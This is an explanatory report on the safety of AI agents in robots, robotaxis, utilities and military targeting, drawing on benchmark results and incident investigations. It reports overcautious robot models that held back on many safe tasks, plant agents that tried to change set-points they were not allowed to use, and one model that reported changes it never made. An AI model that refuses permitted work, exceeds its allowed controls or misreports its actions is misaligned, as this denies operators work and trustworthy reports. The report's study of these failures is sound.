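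The models did even worse with pictures. When researchers asked them to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, between 38.6% and 75% of answers, depending on the model, included something the robot could not safely handle. The best models' most common mistakes involved the shape and type of the robot's gripper. All the models improved when they had more time to reason, but a moving robot may not have that time. The small, fast models that would fit on a robot generally scored lower than the large ones.

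Google DeepMind introduced another version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises an impossible task and asks a person for help when uncertain. The company says that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when someone approached. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature of its robot models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

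The most detailed recent results come from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks, each with an instruction for a robot. In 1,092 tasks the model saw a single picture, often reused in other tasks with a different instruction, and in 540 it saw a short sequence of pictures. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, where something might already have gone wrong, it could also fix the problem itself or call a person. It then had to identify the danger and give a suitable next action, and an answer counted as fully right only if every part was right.

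Claude Opus 5.5 did best, answering 56.1% of questions fully right on single pictures and 61.5% on sequences. The table shows the sequence results for some of the models.

| Model | Fully right | Held back on a safe task | Went straight ahead when it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 42.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.8% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
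| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9% | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1% | 47.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 27.4% | 71.9% | 0.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |

Claude rarely went straight ahead with a dangerous task, and it held back on many safe ones, so its score of 61.5% does not mean that a robot running it would do something dangerous 38.5% of the time. RoboBrain, a model built for robots, had the opposite fault and went ahead with tasks almost regardless of the danger.

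However, recognising a danger did not always lead to a safe action. When GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the danger and chose the right type of response in sequences that called for precautions, its next step or its precautions were still inadequate in 27.1% of cases. Models also differed in when they involved a person. Claude called for help in 22.2% of cases that the robot could have fixed by itself, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to fix 84.9% of the cases that needed a person.

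Safety training made the small Qwen model more accurate and stopped it from proceeding directly with any of the dangerous sequences. But it also held back on nearly three-quarters of the safe ones, and it called a person in 55.6% of the cases it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1%. An owner might well switch off a robot like that, or start approving its requests without reading them.

Ambiguous questions probably explain little of this. Three other experts labelled 320 of the tasks without seeing the reference answers, and their majority choice of response matched the reference answer more than 90% of the time. The larger limitation is that no robot moved, and the pictures came from AI-generated videos because staging real accidents would be dangerous. The tasks also differ from those in ASIMOV, so comparing the two can't show how much models improved in the 14 months between them.

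All these tests concern planning. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) instead tested 24 VLA models, which produce a robot's movements, in simulation. It found that a robot can complete its task unsafely, for example by pressing too hard, and that the models that completed the most tasks were not always the safest. A small trial with a real robot arm also found tasks completed unsafely. Extra training raised one model's safety rate from 85.0% to 90.8%, so about one attempt in 11 was still unsafe. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) adds 66 base scenarios, with hazards that include heat, blocked views and contradictory instructions.

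### Two robotaxi investigations

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US accident investigator, describes what followed in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past without a crash while the stop arms were still out.

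The software had correctly stopped the car, but the person assigned to help it gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus.

Waymo cars committed at least two dozen violations around Austin's school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that human drivers there had committed more than 10,000 a year and that its own record was better. Because far more people than robotaxis drive in Austin, a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encountered stopped school buses. If human drivers encountered them 1,000 times as often as Waymo cars did, 10,000 violations would amount to 10 in the same number of encounters as Waymo had, which is fewer than Waymo's total. If they encountered them only 100 times as often, the figure would be 100, and Waymo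 would be clearly safer.

Waymo updated its cars' software in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the next month. On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A company can update a whole fleet far more quickly than a city can retrain its drivers, but any problem the update misses remains in every car.

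The other case shows a possible benefit. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road between two queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

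Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports Waymo's claim that its car had slowed to 6 mph when it hit the girl, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, because the energy rises with the square of the speed. The comparison is Waymo's own and assumes a driver in the same situation. A person who saw parents dropping off children might already have been driving more slowly than 17 mph, but many real drivers are not fully attentive. Still, a car that brakes sooner than a person could will do less damage in some collisions that neither can avoid.

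### Cautious cars that cause a traffic jam

Machines can also cause problems together even when each works as intended. Odinokov and Yavorskiy give the example of warehouse robots that all follow their rules but end up blocking one another. In an August 2026 study, Qi and Guan looked for a similar effect in traffic.

Qi and Guan based a simulation on a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a 230-metre circular track, with instructions to keep a safe distance at about 30 km/h. Nothing obstructed them, but waves of stopping and starting soon travelled backwards through the traffic. In the simulation, a language model, GLM-4-Flash, replaced the drivers. Every half-second of simulated time, the model received a car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and the difference between their speeds, and chose whether to speed up or slow down. A separate layer of ordinary software prevented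 collisions.

The model's choices varied slightly, even in similar conditions. At one moment, three cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres ahead. The model slowed two by 0.1 metres per second and sped up the third, which had the smallest gap, by 0.5. Such differences gradually closed some gaps until the safety layer braked hard. The car behind then had to brake too, and the disturbance spread. In one run, the first hard braking came after 5.4 seconds.

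When the model drove all 22 cars, they averaged about 20 km/h, compared with 28 km/h under a conventional car-following program, which produced no waves. Randomly varying the conventional cars' acceleration produced less than a tenth as much variation in speed as the model did, so randomness alone does not explain the result. The model kept introducing new differences and reacting to the ones it had already caused. It considered safety throughout its written reasoning, which suggests that careful reasoning by each agent can't guarantee stable traffic.

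Traffic became unstable only when it was dense and the model drove enough of the cars. With 22 cars on the track, the instability began when the model drove about five of them, and six of the 11 runs at that number became congested. With 18 cars it took about nine, and with 14 about 11. With 10 cars, traffic kept flowing even when the model drove them all. At 30 km/h, those 10 cars were about 2.2 seconds apart, close to the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend, compared with 0.7 seconds in the densest case.

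Human drivers produce these waves too, and at the one density where Qi and Guan could compare them directly, the waves moved at about the same speed. But the model's waves began in lighter traffic, which suggests it was a less stable driver than the average person. The study used one language model on a small circular track and did not test any real robotaxi's software. Traffic was also more stable on a larger track with the same density. Qi and Guan expect fewer problems if the model only adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, which would smooth out small fluctuations in its decisions, but they have not compared the two designs on the same track.

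Robotaxis have already blocked traffic. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the software in Waymo's cars treated each dark junction as a four-way stop, as the standard rule requires. Thubron reports that clusters of the cars then sat motionless at the junctions.

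## What can go wrong when AI agents help run power, water and industrial plants?

San Francisco's robotaxis got stuck because the traffic lights had lost power. An error at a power company can affect everything that uses its electricity, and a fault at a waterworks can leave a whole town without water. So far, utilities use AI mainly for forecasts and advice, but researchers have begun to let language-model agents operate simulated grids and, in at least one case, a real industrial plant.

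### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment in plants and utilities. In a town's water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A small, rugged computer called a programmable logic controller compares the level with a target, or set-point, of perhaps 8 metres. If the level is too low, the controller starts a pump. Staff in a control room monitor many such controllers and can change the set-points.

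Protective devices work independently of the controller, the control room and any AI system. A float switch near the top of the tower might cut power to the pump when the water reaches 9.5 metres. Relays disconnect a power line when it carries too much current, and relief valves release steam from a boiler before it bursts. A bad command from an agent should therefore trigger one of these devices before it destroys anything. But they protect the equipment rather than the supply, since a relay that stops a line from overheating also cuts off the electricity it was carrying.

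The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and agencies from six allied countries. The guidance gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level of a plant.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
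| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems for a whole site | Maintenance predictions and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve office work or analyse plant data |

Language models typically work at the top two levels, often on data that the plant has exported. A model there can't open a valve unless someone connects it to the levels below.

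### What AI does now, and what it does alone

Utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). The trade magazine POWER reports that some utilities are also testing cameras that detect cracked poles and chatbots that tell customers when their power should return. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, 42% said their companies were still exploring AI or in the early stages of using it.

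Some AI systems already act without human approval. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the US policy institute RAND, describes one that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings and another that moves electricity use to cheaper times of day. When RAND researchers modelled their effects during a very cold week in Europe, the first system more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Each system has one narrow job, unlike an agent that can choose among many kinds of action.

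Language-model agents for grids are mostly still in the laboratory. A US national laboratory and Amazon are developing tools to help operators sort through information in an emergency, and will test them in the laboratory's control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. In July 2026, the US government funded research on an "agentic grid engine" for local networks (POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Researchers have also used language models to write code for industrial controllers, according to Du and Chan's (2026) survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*.

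Process plants still rely heavily on human operators when something unexpected breaks. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes having an agent suggest a way to recover and a separate program check the suggestion before the plant carries it out.

It may be hard to find out how often AI contributes to mistakes at utilities. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

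### A cheap command and three power lines

Suppose a town uses 210 megawatts (MW) of electricity. A local gas generator supplies 30 MW, and three identical power lines bring in the other 180. Each line can safely carry 100 MW. The table shows how much each working line has to carry.

| | Three lines working | Two lines | One line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator on | 60 MW | 90 MW | 180 MW |
| Generator off | 70 MW | 105 MW | 210 MW |

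One evening, imported electricity becomes cheaper than gas, and the AI agent that manages the town's energy costs shuts down the generator. Each of the three lines now carries 70 MW, well below its limit. Then a tree brings down one of the lines. The other two have to carry 105 MW each, and after a few minutes a relay disconnects one of them. The last line can't carry 210 MW, so its relay disconnects it almost at once and the town loses power.

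This is a cascading failure, in which each part that fails pushes its load onto the others until they fail too. Every relay worked correctly, and the agent's command broke no limit when it was given, so a check on the lines' loads at that moment would have approved it. With the generator on, the town would have kept its power after losing a line. To catch the danger, the check would also have had to calculate what would happen if a line failed next.

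### Operators who are out of practice

In this example, the human operator has a few minutes to prevent the blackout. Disconnecting customers who use 10 MW would bring each of the two remaining lines down to 100 MW and keep the other 200 MW flowing. But an operator who has left such decisions to the agent for two years might spend those minutes looking for the right switches.

CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose manual skills in this way and may miss a danger if the AI misses it. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings or their own senses. Their warning is based on expert judgement, not on measurements of how quickly the skills fade. New York State similarly cited a risk in "growing dependency" after auditing utilities' use of AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

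### Many sites making the same move

Now suppose 20 towns use the same agent, and the same fall in price leads all of them to shut down their 30 MW generators within a minute. The wider grid then has to supply another 600 MW. If it has 400 MW in quick reserve, it can cover only 13 of the towns. If the towns had spread the shutdowns over several hours, other power stations could have increased their output in time. No agent could detect this problem from its own town's data, and 20 copies of one model are especially likely to act at the same moment.

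There is only indirect evidence that AI agents could cause sudden swings in electricity demand. Data centres already cause them as customers, because their demand can drop or oscillate suddenly. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* says this can limit operators' ability to respond in real time. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, sent the industry an alert about these loads, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. AI agents' decisions did not cause these swings, but agents that switched equipment in unison could produce similar ones.

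Using different models in different places would make identical mistakes less likely, but it could make it harder for operators to predict what others will do. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid, and as they gradually gave AI to more operators, the grid as a whole began to perform worse. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to their neighbours' unexpected moves. Operators may therefore need to tell each other what their systems are about to do, even if each system works well by itself.

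### Agents on simulated grids

After a fault on a local grid, engineers isolate the damaged section and reroute electricity to the customers beyond it. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five small, openly available language models on this rerouting in 78,750 simulated attempts. The agents could ask for reports, send a crew to inspect a location, and close switches to connect customers to a neighbouring line. In most versions of the test, some reports were missing or wrong.

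The researchers scored each attempt on a scale where 0 meant it matched the best plan they had found and 1 meant it was no better than doing nothing. At least half of each model's attempts scored 0, but the worst 5% scored at least 0.81, even for the best model. Conventional methods did better when the reports were noisy, with two of them averaging 0.054 and 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

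A separate program checked the agents' actions against the true state of the simulated grid and rejected 15,706 of them. The researchers worked out that 15,142 of these (96.4%) would have broken a physical limit. The most common violation was an overload (8,165 cases), which is consistent with agents moving customers onto a line that was already busy. Such overloads are the first step of a cascade, and only the checking program prevented them. The models were mostly about two years old, so stronger ones might propose fewer unsafe actions.

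*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different problem, using a grid simulator called pandapower. The test included 46 cases for each simulated grid, all with too little voltage support for the software to calculate a stable state. On a real grid, such a shortage can make the voltage collapse. The models could adjust generators and transformers or switch voltage-support devices on and off.

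On the smaller of two grids, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 50.0% and Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8% when they worked as chatbots that had to list all their changes at once. All three solved every case when they worked as agents that could first test each change on a copy of the grid. Using more agents did not always help. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 63.0% of cases as a single agent but only 15.2% when three agents divided the work, largely because it often failed to give its answer in the required format.

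These scores do not show that the agents are ready to run a grid. The researchers counted a case as solved even if some voltages remained outside the normal range, and they chose cases they knew had a solution. They also ran each combination of model, setup and case just once. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends a stricter measure, which counts a case as solved only if the agent succeeds on all of several attempts. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each attempt would succeed ten times in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

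### Agents on a real plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change settings on real equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Their plant, which several research groups use every day, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In each run, an agent had to adjust one set-point to raise either the chamber's temperature or the moisture of the air leaving it.

The agents reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. All eight moisture runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. The two failures were temperature runs that began after other people's daytime experiments had warmed the chamber, and the target may have been out of reach.

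The agents did not need a person's approval for each command, but a safety program checked every one. It refused 25 of the 61 commands it received:

- 15 tried to change a set-point that the agent was not allowed to use in that run.
- 9 would have exceeded the limit on total change.
- 1 would have changed a setting too far in a single step.

The first figure overstates how reckless the agents were, because the researchers had not told them which set-point they were allowed to change. In 11 of the 15 cases, the agent tried to change the chilled water temperature, which the plant's own notes recommend adjusting along with the supply air. The agents were following sensible advice, but without the safety program those commands would have gone straight to the controller.

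The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, an agent reported set-point changes that it had never made. In one, GLM-5.2, a large openly available model, issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. It twice found that the set-point had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on those reports might have sent a technician to repair a working machine. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the plant's data at every turn, and 4% to 19% of its claims per run were unsupported, compared with 24% to 68% for GLM-5.2.

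Joo and Kim also tested whether agents would learn from the plant's past. They gave four models old incidents to diagnose and a tool for searching the operators' journal. The models used the tool in only 4 of 80 trials, but they generally used the relevant lesson when the researchers put it directly into the instructions. If a utility only gives its agent access to thousands of incident reports, the agent may therefore repeat an old mistake.

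### What intruders have done, and what they have claimed

Attackers disrupted physical equipment long before they had AI agents. *PLCBench* (2026) cites the Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton attacks as proof that someone who compromises industrial control or protection systems can affect physical operations. It also explains that access to a controller may not be enough to do this, because a command can be irrelevant to the process, the controller's own program can overwrite it, or its effect may be too weak to last.

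Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes criminals who used Claude to break into companies, steal data and demand money. At one energy company, they claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim and does not say that they changed the current in any charger. Extortionists have good reason to exaggerate, since a frightened company may pay more.

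The claim would matter if it were true, because a home charger typically draws about 7 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them stopping together would cut demand by 70 megawatts. But Anthropic documents in detail only the theft of data, including more than a terabyte from a technology provider.

### What the agencies ask operators to do

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025, and WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed it on the next day in WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The guidance asks operators to:

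- check whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI;
- keep language models out of safety decisions;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop;
- send data out to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access to the plant's network;
- test the system away from live equipment first;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
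- record the AI's decisions separately from those of people and other machines;
- require suppliers to disclose AI features and let operators switch them off.

The agencies want a human in the loop because, when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Joo and Kim's agents would not meet that recommendation because they changed set-points without human approval, even though a safety program limited them. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design closer to the agencies' advice on fallbacks. The design simulates and checks each plan, and the plant's safety system takes over if no safe plan is found in time.

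All of this is voluntary. CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international standards for AI are mostly meant for office computing, so a utility has little to test a product against. In a firmer alert in May 2026, NERC called on grid companies to take "essential actions", but the alert covers data centres as users of electricity, not AI agents in the control room.

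## What do AI agents change in decisions to use military force?

AI agents can influence the decision to order a strike through the advice they give, and in some weapons, software picks the target. Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building, whereas a utility can restore power after an agent makes a mistake. The order to strike is also a political judgement, since someone has to decide who counts as an enemy and how much harm to civilians a target justifies.

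### Advising on targets and choosing them

The decision chain fits an air strike fairly well. Analysts collect intelligence (information), list possible targets (options) and rank them (recommendation). A commander then orders a strike (choice), and a crew or a missile carries it out (execution). Decision-support software helps with the first three steps. It can also help with higher-level decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

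An autonomous weapon also chooses the target. After someone activates it, its software compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks when they match. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. By this definition, a drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot selects every target, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to contain AI. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval.

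The two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warned that overloaded officials might carry out an agent's proposals with very little thought, which would effectively leave the agent in charge.

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Suppose an agent estimates that bombing a weapons store at noon would kill about 12 people in a nearby market, and that bombing it at midnight would kill about two. If the estimate is sound, midnight is clearly better. But no calculation can establish whether destroying the store is worth two lives, and the decision can't be reversed after the bomb has fallen.

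### Language models in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Military officials have confirmed that AI helped, but only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces used a variety of AI tools to sift through data, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI did the initial screening so that human analysts could concentrate on verification. Hawkins would not name the tools or their suppliers (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

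The more specific claims come from unnamed sources. They said that the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from satellites and other sources, and that Anthropic's Claude ran on it. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays the Washington Post's account that Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack, gave exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The same sources said that commanders had previously needed weeks for such planning, and that US forces had also used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

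Manson's unnamed sources also described Claude as central to the Iran operations. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment or did not respond. The Defense Department's later court case with Anthropic confirmed that the department had been using Claude, but not what Claude did in Iran. None of these accounts describes Claude launching a strike without a person's approval.

Cooper's assurance is hard to assess from the pace of the strikes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and analysts had probably checked many targets before the war began. To assess his assurance, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they rejected one. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate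 it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 175 people, most of them schoolgirls and staff. TRT World cites a New York Times report that a preliminary US investigation held American forces responsible. Investigators believed officers had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence. A partition had separated the school from a military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. Craig Jones, a researcher at Newcastle University, said in March that nobody could yet rule out that an AI tool had also mistaken the school for a military building.

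An agent that ranks targets from an old database will repeat the database's mistakes, whether or not an AI tool was involved at Minab. It may also make them harder to notice, because it can present an outdated entry with exact coordinates and a high priority. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must therefore know when to question a machine's recommendation.

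Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that leaders mistook the speed and scale of strikes for victory. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. A tool that produces targets quickly helps a commander decide what to hit next, but it doesn't help them judge whether hitting more targets will end the war.

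### How language models play nuclear crises

Researchers can't observe how an AI agent would advise a president during a nuclear crisis, so they use simulations. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five now-obsolete language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict, and the researchers ran each setup 10 times. All five models escalated in ways that were difficult to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

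In February 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) described a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios. On every turn, each player predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

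In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the opponent's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
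| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. A buyer who had tested it only on crises without a deadline would have thought it very cautious. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of those differences.

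Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent that the attack was unintended. GPT-5.2 started all-out war twice, both times through such an accident after it had already chosen an extreme move. Only Gemini started all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

No later study appears to have repeated Payne's games, but other studies have tested related questions. In 2025, Elbaum and Panter partly replicated the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, starting from the neutral scenario. They ran each version 10 times. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut its average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language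 models in national security are premature. Their results also suggest that a careless or aggressive user could make a model escalate more just as easily.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest of these studies. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models chose to threaten nuclear use more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

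Part of the gap between a rate below 2% and Payne's 95% comes from what each study counted. Payne's figure is the share of games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and an average game had about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of such games would include one. The rest of the gap is probably because the models in Payne's games faced an opponent who kept attacking. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models made separate choices between negotiating, matching an opponent and escalating, and they escalated in only one of more than 700 decisions.

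### What a simulated leader can show about a real one

These experiments are evidence about how language models behave, but Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that they offer little evidence about human leaders. Wargames normally put people under pressure to study how they reason. A language model can't replace those people because it has no family in the target area and no general objecting to its decisions.

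Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war early. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on published text would have learned about the threats but not the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

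The setup of Payne's games may also have encouraged aggression. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and in one scenario the model playing a rising power read that its opportunity might not come again. But real officials would also give a model goals and background, so its sensitivity to them matters. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

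In the experiments so far, models' advice has not been stable enough to rely on. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An official who asked once would not know that a second attempt might have produced the opposite advice. The advice can also change with the language a model reasons in. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

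Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, which would have provided a useful comparison. They cite earlier work by Lamparth and others, which found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Even if current models had the same tendency, a president would also hear other advice, and no experiment has measured how much a model's recommendation would affect the decision.

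### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles. None had detected any, and the alarm was over within minutes.

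On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed missiles on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. Staff telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command, whose own equipment showed no attack. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had caused the false warning by putting the digit 2 into messages where the number of missiles should have been zero.

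Both checks worked because the satellites and radars did not depend on the part that had failed. Suppose two checks each miss one false alarm in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same alarm once in 10,000 cases. If they both rely on the same faulty message, the figure stays at one in 100 despite the second check.

A second AI agent is easy to add and may look like an independent opinion, but two agents that consulted the same old database would both have listed the Minab school as a target. A recent photograph might have revealed the mistake, since the building was painted bright blue and pink and sports fields were marked on the ground.

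The officers of 1979 and 1980 also had a few minutes to question what their screens showed. An agent that summarises the data faster could give people more time for such checks. It could equally lead commanders to expect a decision sooner, leaving no extra time to check.

### When waiting for a person costs lives

The best argument for letting machines act alone comes from defence against missiles. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, travelling at 300 metres per second. It will hit in 50 seconds. If a sailor needs 20 seconds to understand the alert and approve a shot, there is time to respond to one missile. If 10 arrive together and the sailor has to approve each shot separately, approving all 10 takes 200 seconds, and most of the missiles will get through.

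People also make deadly mistakes. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing. Rivera and colleagues list similar arguments for military AI: it can process more information than people can, decide faster and perhaps be less emotional.

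Machines have failed in similar ways. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Neither accident shows whether people or machines make fewer errors overall. That would require error rates for both in similar situations, and militaries have not published enough data to compare them.

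The need for speed is also a much weaker argument for automating attacks on fixed targets. A building will usually still be there in an hour, so a commander who waits for a new photograph loses little. A ship's crew can't wait when a missile is coming, and an automatic gun that shoots only at objects flying fast towards the ship is unlikely to kill a civilian. A military can therefore allow automatic defence without also allowing automatic attack.

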